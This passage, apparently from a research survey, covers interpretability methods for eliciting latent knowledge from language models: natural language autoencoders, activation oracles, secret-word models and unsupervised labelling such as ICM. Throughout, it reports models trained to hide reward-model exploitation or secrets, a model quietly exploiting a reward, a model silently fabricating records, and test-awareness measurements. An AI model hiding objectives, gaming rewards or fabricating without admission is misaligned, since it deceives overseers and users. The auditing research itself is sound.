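The descriptions also became more informative during training, as measured by five tests with known answers. Some gains were small, such as the rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of classification questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so these results compare stages of training and don't show that an autoencoder finds anything hidden.

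The case studies are more useful evidence, because the researchers checked each one by another method. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. It's hard to think of a question that would have drawn this hint from an oracle.

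In another case, the model was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model's hidden state. When they added it at sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time. The state that the description identified therefore influenced the rhyme.

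The main test on latent knowledge was an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from documents about an invented study, that the reward models used in training have certain biases. It exploited these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and hid this. Another model had to discover why the target behaved this way. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the target's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading hidden states.

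Two details make this result less general. The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained traces of the invented study and could have supplied the explanation. The researchers also trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained at a later layer produced descriptions of the model's individual habits but not the reason behind them. An auditor who did not know what to look for would not have known which layer to choose.

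### Reconstruction as a constraint

Reconstruction plays the role that negation consistency plays in CCS, and it also needs no labels. It rewards a description that contains enough information to recover the hidden state. Its great advantage is that it works for any hidden state, without a negation, list of options or numerical scale.

It also has a version of the sign ambiguity. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score depends on which words carry which meaning. Write V for the verbaliser, R for the reconstructor and σ for any rule that replaces each text with a different one and can be reversed. Let the verbaliser apply σ to its descriptions, and let the reconstructor undo σ before reading them. Then

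R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

and every rebuilt vector stays the same. For example, σ could swap "true" and "false" throughout. Every verdict in the descriptions would then be reversed, with no change in the loss.

The warm start and the penalty on unusual wording tie the descriptions to ordinary English. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled even as the FVE kept rising. With the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a private code, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. The reconstructor thus seems to respond to the ordinary meaning of the words. But that meaning comes from summaries by Claude, which saw only the text and had to guess what another model would be computing, including whether it believed a sentence.

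Even a description in plain English can score well without reporting anything the model has worked out, most simply by repeating the input. The reconstructor began as a copy of the layers that produced the state, so giving it the original text should lead to a similar state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw descriptions quote whole sentences from the input. The length limit prevents descriptions from copying long texts in full, but a single sentence fits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction can keep improving while some useful content declines.

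A description can also contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. To measure the effect of such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, so the reward somewhat encourages true claims. But deleting a false claim increased the error more when the claim was related to the topic than when it was unrelated. A false detail that names the correct dynasty can help place the vector in the right region, and the reward depends only on the vector's position. The effects were noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

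*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes two properties of a claim that the reward does not separate. A claim is "grounded" if reversing it alone worsens the reconstruction, and it is true if it fits the source. A false claim can be grounded. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï reports, shows how much the two properties can differ. An autoencoder that started from implausible descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard one.

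### Representing a claim and believing it

All these claims are about the input text, so a reader can check them against it. Claims about the model's attitude toward the text are harder to check. To predict the next word after "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model has to represent the sentence whether or not it treats the sentence as true, because the text may go on to correct the error or build on it.

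*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) divides descriptions into a clause that identifies a state and a clause that characterises what the state does. For the state after "Sydney", the identifying clause could be "a sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital", and the characterising clause could add either that the model treats the sentence as true or that it treats it as false. If the reconstructor uses only the information in the identifying clause, both versions earn the same reward.

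A small calculation shows how much this depends on the reconstructor. Suppose that hidden states after true and false sentences differ along one direction, with negative values for false sentences, and that the state after "Sydney" has the value −0.05. Suppose also that a reconstructor that responds to verdicts assigns −0.05 to descriptions with "rejects", +0.05 to those with "accepts" and 0 to those without a verdict, and that all other errors are equal. The table gives the squared error along this direction for four descriptions that start with the same identifying clause.

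| What the description adds | Reconstructor ignores verdicts | Reconstructor responds to verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| The model accepts the sentence as true | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| The model rejects the sentence as false | 0.0025 | 0 |
| A teacher would mark the sentence wrong | 0.0025 | 0 |

In the middle column, all four descriptions reconstruct the state equally well, though they differ on whether the model believes the sentence. In the last column, the reward favours a negative verdict only weakly. With the figures used above for an FVE of 0.7, the average total error is 0.15, which is 15 times the largest entry in the table. A description that captures the topic or grammar slightly better could easily earn a higher reward despite the wrong verdict. The truth direction may be more prominent in some states, as it was for the simple statements about cities that Poulis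 and colleagues studied. But an autoencoder has to describe text of every kind, where differences in topic and style add far more variation.

The last two rows stay tied even for a reconstructor that responds to verdicts. If "the model rejects it" and "a teacher would mark it wrong" produce the same rebuilt vector, the reward cannot separate the model's own view from its prediction of someone else's. This is the human simulator problem applied to the choice of words. It would also arise for a weak model that believed Sydney was the capital, because its state might fit "the model accepts the sentence" and "most people would accept the sentence" equally well.

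An oracle's answer to "Is this statement true?" may reflect its own knowledge rather than the target model's. If the statement names the wrong capital, the oracle may recover it from the hidden state and answer "no" because its own weights contain the right one, even if the target believed the statement. Asking what the target believes does not help much either, because the training data contain no observed beliefs from which the oracle could have learned to tell the two questions apart.

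Denamganaï points out that asking whether a claim is true amounts to choosing between the claim and its negation. Using negation would add this comparison to autoencoder training, which requires each description to match one state but not to rule out competing descriptions of it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the belief that a conversation is a test. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if at least one description referred to being evaluated. Anthropic reports that responses met this criterion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The rates also changed as expected when the researchers made test prompts more realistic or pushed the hidden states towards or away from awareness of testing. This is good evidence that the descriptions track some difference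 between tests and ordinary use. But the researchers acknowledge that the model's true belief cannot be observed, and Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes.

An experiment that edited a supposed belief comes closer to the test of use that Herrmann and Levinstein propose. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the hidden state at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. Unlike the edit in the rhyme experiment, this one did not name the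 new answer, so it did more than make one word more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's latent belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector acts like a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. A model can follow such a statement as an instruction, or treat it as part of a game, without believing it. The setting is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the behaviour did not seem to recur on the public version of the model. A comparable experiment for the Sydney sentence would have to change "accepts" to "rejects" and give the model a task that depends on where the capital is, such as addressing a letter to the Australian parliament.

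## Tests of activation decoders against known facts

Nobody can observe what a model believes about its reward, so when editing a description changes the model's behaviour, the result can be interpreted in more than one way. A cleaner test is to check whether the decoder's output contains a fact the experimenter already knows. Researchers can train the fact into a model or take it from a record that the decoder never receives.

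### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built the secret-word models that many later studies use. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a common noun, such as "smile". The word never appears in the training text, so each model has to infer it from the hints. Plain questions never drew out the word, and adversarial questions did so 2.4% of the time.

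Two simple methods for reading hidden states did somewhat better. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to a middle-layer state to get the words the model would predict if it stopped there. The top word was the secret 16.5% of the time. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and the most active entry pointed to the secret 12% of the time. But a second language model that read only the hints guessed the word 54.5% of the time, so the secret was not well hidden from other players.

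*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which soon followed from the same group, added secrets that are harder to guess. The researchers trained one model to follow an encoded instruction about style without revealing it. Others gave advice that suited a user of one gender while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. A small auditor model read one exchange and guessed the secret, with or without the output of a tool that reads hidden states. For direct demands, the researchers also tried stronger questioning methods that change the form of the conversation so that the refusals learned in training no longer apply. The table gives the auditor's success in percent. For the instruction, the figure is a similarity score for the best of five guesses.

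| Secret | Type of question | Exchange alone | Best reading of internals | Best questioning technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Ordinary | 42.1 | 85.1 | not tested |
| Instruction | Ordinary | 23.7 | 48.8 | not tested |
| Gender | Ordinary | 51.8 | 85.4 | not tested |
| Word | Direct demand | 1.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Instruction | Direct demand | 13.4 | 52.2 | 96.8 |
| Gender | Direct demand | 50.5 | 87.0 | 97.7 |

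Reading internals helped in every row, but questioning helped more wherever the researchers compared the two. The column for internals also overstates what an auditor could expect, because it shows the best tool for each row, and an auditor who did not know the secret could not have known which tool to trust. Labelled dictionary entries, for example, gave 87.0 for gender but only 1.4 for the word, and on ordinary questions they lowered the score for the instruction to 19.9.

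The secret word is the clearest example of why hidden states may not help an auditor. The model has to use the word to give a hint but not to refuse a demand for it, so its hidden states may contain little trace of the word when it refuses. Cywiński and colleagues also report that an earlier draft of their paper overstated what reading internals could do. They had trained the word and gender models on little besides the secret, which biased the hidden states towards it and made the tools unrealistically effective on the word models. They also trained the current versions on ten times as much unrelated conversation.

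### Reading what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and the original can isolate what the fine-tuning changed by subtracting one model's hidden state from the other's at the same token of the same text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave such differences to autoencoders trained only on the original models' whole hidden states.

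It isn't obvious that an autoencoder can decode a difference between states, so the researchers first tested it on word analogies. They added the states for "king" and "woman", subtracted the state for "man" and checked whether the description contained "queen". Across about 30,000 such analogies, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the right word when the researchers read the states at the words themselves, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

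The method recovered the word for most of the secret-word models, which were built on four different original models. The results for "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" are weaker evidence, because the descriptions mentioned those words for every model, whatever its secret. Further training on differences raised the share of descriptions that named the secret from 9.2% to 35.8% for unfamiliar models built on a small Qwen model, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for a Gemma model.

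The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the secret word was readable before the model had received a question. That helps an auditor, but it also means that the fine-tuning left a constant mark on the model. The method works less well on broader changes. One version of Qwen had been trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and the original model's autoencoder could no longer reconstruct its states usefully. In another test, an auditing agent had to identify the subject of the narrow training that had made three models give harmful advice more generally. The agent scored 2.67 out of 5 with autoencoders, 3.18 with oracles, 3.55 with a simpler method that needs no trained decoder, and 1.80 when it could only question the models.

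### Oracles that miss what they saw all the time

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that oracles trained on a model's own hidden states read that model less accurately than an oracle trained on the original model it was made from. Bersia and Gaintseva made versions of Qwen3-8B with five different secret words and trained a separate oracle on the hidden states of each. On models trained only to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time.

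Each oracle's blind spot is specific to the secret word of the model it was trained on. Given a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the leaf model assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the moon oracle did the reverse. A linear probe on the oracle's hidden states still identified the secret word far more often than chance, so the information did reach the oracle. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word most consistently, so the information seems to be lost between the oracle's internal state and its answer.

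A plausible cause is that a mark present in every training example doesn't help an oracle predict the right answer, so the oracle learns to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only oracles, but an autoencoder trained on a secret-keeping model could develop the same gap. Its reconstructor ends in a linear map with a constant, which can supply whatever all the states have in common, so including that information in the description would not improve the reconstruction. A decoder trained on the original model avoids the problem, but this requires access to the original. The differences were much smaller for models that had also learned to refuse, which all the oracles read poorly.

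### Facts that nobody planted

Other tests use recorded facts about texts that no researcher trained into the model. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing chose three properties that help a model predict the next word but its training as an assistant probably never taught it to report. These were the native language of people writing essays in English (nine languages), the period of a book published between 1700 and 1920 (three periods) and the age of a blogger (three groups). They removed texts that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B named each property twice, once from the text and once from an autoencoder's descriptions of its hidden states at four to eight points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

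This is some of the best evidence that a decoder can bring out information that a model holds but doesn't report. However, the comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because its warm start trained it to write summaries like those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen3-8B answered from the text without this training, which might have narrowed the gap, as fine-tuning did when Liu and colleagues compared probes with outputs.

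Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B. A decoder can reveal only information that is in a model's activations but missing from its answers, and for these properties, there is less of that information as models improve. To test a stronger model, researchers would need properties that help it predict text but that it still cannot report. Such properties, and texts with reliable labels for them, will be harder to find.

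Two further tests concern the model's own behavior. In one, Qwen3-8B read 30 exam questions with a black square next to the right option, then a final question with the square next to a wrong one. Bazzani and Mossing collected wrong answers to the final question and asked it again without the square. A correct answer this time meant that the square had misled the model, while the same wrong answer meant that it would have erred anyway. A judge then read a description of the hidden state at the last square and had to decide which of the two had happened. An earlier test with such squares covered only whether they marked right answers, which is a fact about the text, whereas this one depends on what the model would have done with a different text. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and no change to the method affected them.

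The other test looked for silent fabrication. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the episodes in which it reliably invented a record or status without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". In transcripts without fabrication, the judge raised a false alarm about 1% of the time. However, the detection rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

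### Mathematics that the model never writes down

When a model must answer a problem immediately, any intermediate steps have to happen in its hidden states. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer about 4,900 competition problems with only a number, and described the hidden state just before that number. A judge counted a success if any of five descriptions mentioned a technique that could have led to the model's answer, such as "using Vieta's formula", which relates the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients.

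This test is easy to pass because it checks only whether a description mentions a suitable technique, not which calculation the model performed. If a description says the problem is about the roots of a polynomial, it has a good chance of also mentioning Vieta's formulas, whether or not the model used them.

A case from the original autoencoder study is better supported. A Claude model received a wrong result from a rigged calculator, ignored it and gave its own answer. Šekrst and Geld report that, according to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model did this because it had already worked out an answer. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another, confirmed this explanation. This establishes that the model had computed the answer itself, but doesn't show the steps it used.

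### Wider input and fewer inventions

The standard autoencoder takes its input from one layer at one token. Bazzani and Mossing gave their verbaliser more input. It receives the states of layers 8 to 35 at the chosen token, though the reconstructor still has to rebuild only layer 24. This helped with several secret words that are easier to read in early layers. The verbaliser also receives an average of the states at all earlier tokens, weighted by how well each one matches the current state. This mainly improved results on the test on book periods.

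The third change is meant for long transcripts, where describing every token takes too much compute. A separate version of the autoencoder was also trained on plain averages over up to 256 neighbouring tokens. The effect of averaging depends on how many tokens carry the information. In an average over 16 tokens, a signal at only one of them shrinks to a sixteenth of its strength, while a signal at all 16 keeps its full strength and unrelated content partly cancels out. The secret word, which is strongest at the start of the assistant's reply, became harder to recover as the window grew. Fabrication became easier to detect as the window grew, until the window was longer than the invented passage.

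To reduce false claims, they added a short final phase in which Claude Opus 4.8 checks each description against the text and against several continuations sampled from the model. It assigns a score s from 1 to 9, and the reward becomes

reward = reconstruction reward + 0.0213 · (s − 5) / 4

The correction is at most 0.0213 either way, but it accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. But when the same checking applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a passage about a Korean language programme that hands out Cornell gift cards, the ordinary autoencoder placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola. The version with constant checking described a "likely university setting", which is unlikely to be wrong but gives little information. The judge also ignores any claim it cannot check, including claims about the model's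 inner state, so the correction does not affect the statements an auditor would most want to rely on.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often decoders invent details. The researchers took the last hidden state from each of 250 one-sentence patient summaries, which gave a name, an age and a complaint. When asked for the patient's name, three decoders trained on questions and answers, including an activation oracle and LatentQA, invented one in 87% to 99% of cases and gave the right one in 1% to 9%.

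Their remedy separates reading from answering. One model rebuilds the text from the hidden state without seeing a question, and another answers from the rebuilt text alone. To improve the first model, the researchers sample eight reconstructions of each text and train it to prefer those with a higher reward:

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G measures whether the reconstruction preserves the gist, D whether it supports an answer to a question of detail, and A how well its names and numbers match the original. The new method mostly left names out, inventing them in only 10% of cases and giving the right name in only 3%. The preference training also reduced accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the level a model reaches with no information. Since the method aims to reproduce the source text, a secret that doesn't appear there would count as an error.

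### Better reconstruction, worse answers

Bazzani and Mossing built one autoencoder that combined the input from several layers, the input from earlier tokens and the final check, but left out the averaging. It did better than the standard autoencoder in most tests. Training for longer was less reliable. Every score rose steeply in the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, although reconstruction kept improving, only the recovery of secret words continued to improve, and it did so for most of the training. The scores for misleading hints and bloggers' ages stayed flat, and those for book periods and mathematical techniques fell.

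They suggest a different reason for each pattern. Flat scores may mean that the hidden states hold no more information to find. Opus 4.8 also did worse on bloggers' ages than on the other two properties, so the text itself may carry little evidence of age. Falling scores suggest that the information is present but helps little with reconstruction. A description has limited space, so if quoting the end of a sentence brings the rebuilt vector closer than naming the century, training will favour the quotation. Scores that are still rising suggest that the autoencoder has yet to learn something that would increase its reward.

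Only tests with known answers reveal the falling scores. So someone training an autoencoder for an audit and watching its reconstruction error would keep training well past the point where some of its descriptions were most useful.

### Predicting what an edit would change

The least favourable results concern the causes of ordinary behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) collected thousands of odd replies to real users and found the causes by editing the prompts. In one example, a program contains a function `randomNum(max, min)` that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, usually giving 9 as the upper limit. When the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies,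 which showed that the original names had caused it.

Such experiments produce claims whose truth is known. Each claim states that a certain edit would noticeably change how often the behaviour occurs. It counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or from the transcript and up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

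None of the three tools improved the predictions for Gemma 3 or Qwen3-8B. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result. Changing how many calls the predictor could make or how many tokens it could inspect moved the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success.

The predictor took the tools' output into account, and sometimes the output helped. In other cases it lacked the relevant information or misled the predictor, and the helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. The output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it almost never connected them. Among the claims whose edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had autoencoder descriptions with an explicit statement of the form "X causes Y".

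The hidden states may not contain that connection. While Gemma 3 reads the program, its states can record that an input is called `max` and that the answer will be 9. But whether a different name would change the answer depends on how the model's weights would process a text it has not received. In a further experiment consistent with this explanation, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that access to its own internals helped a model.

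Decoders might still be useful for suggesting causes for an auditor to test, but language models can sometimes guess the cause without one. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only descriptions of four behaviours that the original autoencoder study had explained. The cause that the autoencoder had pointed to was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the Russian replies to English messages, Opus 4.1 guessed faulty training data first in nine attempts out of ten. The guess is easy once somebody has noticed the behaviour and described it well, so this is weaker evidence about whether decoders help to find odd behaviour in thousands of transcripts.

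One limit of the study is that the predictor could not change the prompt or the hidden states, since that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Some edits may also be unpredictable by any method, so the best possible score is unknown. Finally, the null result is about causes that a change of wording can isolate, and does not directly show how well decoders detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

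### Why planted secrets and natural behaviour differ

A secret planted in a model is easy to spot in its hidden states when nothing in the conversation explains it, such as "moon" when the model is about to discuss the weather. For secret-word models, Karvonen and colleagues describe checking which concepts are active when the reply begins and flagging those that appear nowhere in the text. Narrow fine-tuning makes the secret even easier to find because it leaves traces in places where the secret is irrelevant. A feature of the prompt that causes a behaviour doesn't stand out in this way, because the prompt explains its presence. If a model is reading a program with an input called `max`, we would expect to find `max` in its hidden states, along with dozens of other things.

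The two groups of tests also differ in whether the decoder must identify what a state contains, such as a secret word, or what that content does, such as the effect of an edit. Native languages and book periods help to separate this difference from whether somebody planted the answer, because they are content that nobody planted. The decoder succeeded on them, at least for a small model. On misleading hints, which arose without fine-tuning but concern a cause, it did not improve after early training. These results suggest that the kind of question matters at least as much as whether somebody planted the answer, though a fair test would also need a planted cause that leaves no unusual content behind.

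Šekrst and Geld argued for a similar distinction in October 2026, between identifying a state and characterising what it does. Their example of a test for the second is an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated an internal feature for Texas before it answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Unlike a description that merely mentions Texas, the explanation predicted the effect of the replacement, and would have failed the test if it were wrong.

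Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where it is least needed. An auditor can use other methods to check a claim about a rhyme or a calculator. But the known answers about hidden objectives come from models in which researchers planted the objective, and an auditor has no such record for a model in ordinary use.

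## Tests on questions that people answer badly

Researchers can score a method on a secret they planted in a model because they know the answer, but they can't measure how often it is right on questions that nobody can answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* for not running experiments in fields where human experts struggle. Researchers usually substitute tasks with known answers on which people do badly, or tasks where the method may learn only from limited labels. In sandwiching, for example, they let a method use only non-experts' labels, then score it against experts.

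### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* as a way to label a set of claims true or false without an answer key. ICM uses the model's output probabilities and not its hidden states, so it tests how much a model can be brought to state and doesn't test for knowledge the model leaves unstated.

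Suppose a prompt contains many solutions to maths problems, each followed by "True" or "False", and then one solution without a label. If the labels follow a concept the model knows, such as mathematical correctness, the model can predict the missing one with confidence. If somebody assigned them at random, it can't. ICM gives a labelled set D the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − C(D)

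where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and C(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. The rules for contradictions are simple. Two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be true, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Without C(D), the search can settle on giving every claim the same label, which is easy to predict.

No known method finds the best labels for thousands of examples in reasonable time, so ICM searches step by step.

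1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, labelled or not, and give it the label that the model considers most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T). Then return to step 2.

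T starts at 10 and shrinks, so the search becomes more selective. It keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 points 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time at the thousandth.

Step 3 is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is weak. With α at its starting value of 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, about as much as reducing one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.86. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions.

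ICM also uses the meaning of the labels to address the sign ambiguity. Reversing every label in a set of comparisons creates no contradictions, but the model assigns a higher probability to "True" than to "False" after "honesty is more harmless than lying", which favours the correct labels over the reversed ones.

The next step is to fine-tune the model on the labels and test it on new examples. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3.1 models after training on three kinds of labels.

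| Task | Answer key or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA answers | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca comparisons | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On Alpaca, the first column refers to training labels from one human rater per comparison, and the test uses the majority view of four raters. ICM therefore predicted average human opinion better than training on individual raters' labels did. This is useful, but it isn't an example of eliciting knowledge that people lack.

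Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels that had random errors. Models learned better from ICM's labels, probably because its errors fit the model's understanding of the task. This helps on a benchmark, but on a question without an answer key, ICM's mistakes would form a coherent pattern instead of looking like noise.

### A task on which the model beats people

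The gender task comes closest to a question that people cannot check. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task is to pick the one more likely to be the man's. Five native English speakers were right on 60% of test pairs, where guessing gives 50%. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Prompting with the people's own labels did worse.

So a model can do better than people at a task without help from anyone who knows the answers. But the bloggers had reported their gender, and a model's training text contains many passages in which writers mention theirs. There is no such record for a question that nobody has answered. The task also doesn't involve a popular false belief, which a model could reproduce as coherently as the truth.

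Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a task they designed to be impossible. They invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem corresponds to this preference. The result illustrates the method's assumption that ICM finds whichever concept organises the examples most naturally for the model. If that concept is what educated people believe, ICM will label the examples according to those beliefs.

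In a larger trial, they used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. The reward models differed more than the assistants did. On two difficult test sets, most were close to chance, but the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so the human labels supplied something that the model's own judgments did not.

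### Simpler methods reach similar accuracy

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which components of ICM mattered. Their main alternative is bootstrapping. The model first labels some examples without help. Eight of these labels, half "True" and half "False", go into a prompt for labelling further examples, and the new labels go into a longer prompt. In the version with a consistency rule, the highest-confidence answer to each question counts as true, and every answer that contradicts it counts as false.

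The experiments measured how much of the performance gap each method closed between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Bootstrapping with the consistency rule closed 83% to 100% of the gap, and a prompt with a few randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93%. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so much of the improvement that looked like hidden knowledge came from showing the model what the task was. These models had not been trained as assistants, and a bare question often gives such a model too little information to predict what kind of text should follow.

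A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), gives a reason for the similar results. It analyses bootstrapping as an approximate way of sampling coherent sets of labels. The paper calculates coherence from the probability of each label given the earlier ones, whereas ICM uses the probability of each label given all the others. In the paper's version, the log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole list, so both bootstrapping and ICM favour sets of labels with a high joint probability under the model.

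Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without an answer key, nobody would have known when to stop the search. It also took hours, because each step has to recheck the labels already assigned, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

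Their post weakens two of the original results. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the answer key, because it required all answers with the same correct label to receive the same predicted label. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the wrong answers listed include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The search had to label these all true or all false, so recognising one as wrong was enough to label the rest correctly. ICM's 91% on this dataset is therefore not a fully label-free result.

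On the gender task, the model scored about 75% in their version when simply asked, compared with about 65% in the original. They suspect that differences in the prompts explain part of this gap. Giving the model correct examples raised its score only from 75% to about 78%. The model still did much better than the five people, but it had most of that advantage without ICM.

The label-free methods also match fine-tuning on correct labels only when there are few training examples. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger training runs teach the model something new, which methods that rely on the model's existing knowledge cannot do. They see no strong reason to expect these techniques to extract superhuman knowledge,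 because some salient and consistent human beliefs are wrong.

They also tried a label-free probe on hidden states, inspired by mutual predictability. It did about as well as CCS on a few datasets. They explain that, in a probe, predicting labels from one another amounts to separating the two groups by a wide margin, which the confidence term in CCS already rewards.

### Models that answer falsely for Bob

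Mallen and colleagues do read hidden states in their experiments. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". For sums, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 31 + 47 = 88 true and 31 + 47 = 78 false. When asked whether a city is the capital of its region, it answers yes if the city is the region's largest and no otherwise. They fine-tuned eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

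Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty. Sums get harder as the smaller number increases, and questions about cities are harder for small cities. The main test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts, where people can confirm the answers, and applies it to the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts, where the model's output is unreliable.

The result depends on the layer. Probes at middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer, while some at later layers switched to Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe's AUROC on Alice's easy questions came close to its best value. A layer ℓ qualified if

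AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 · (best AUROC − 0.5)

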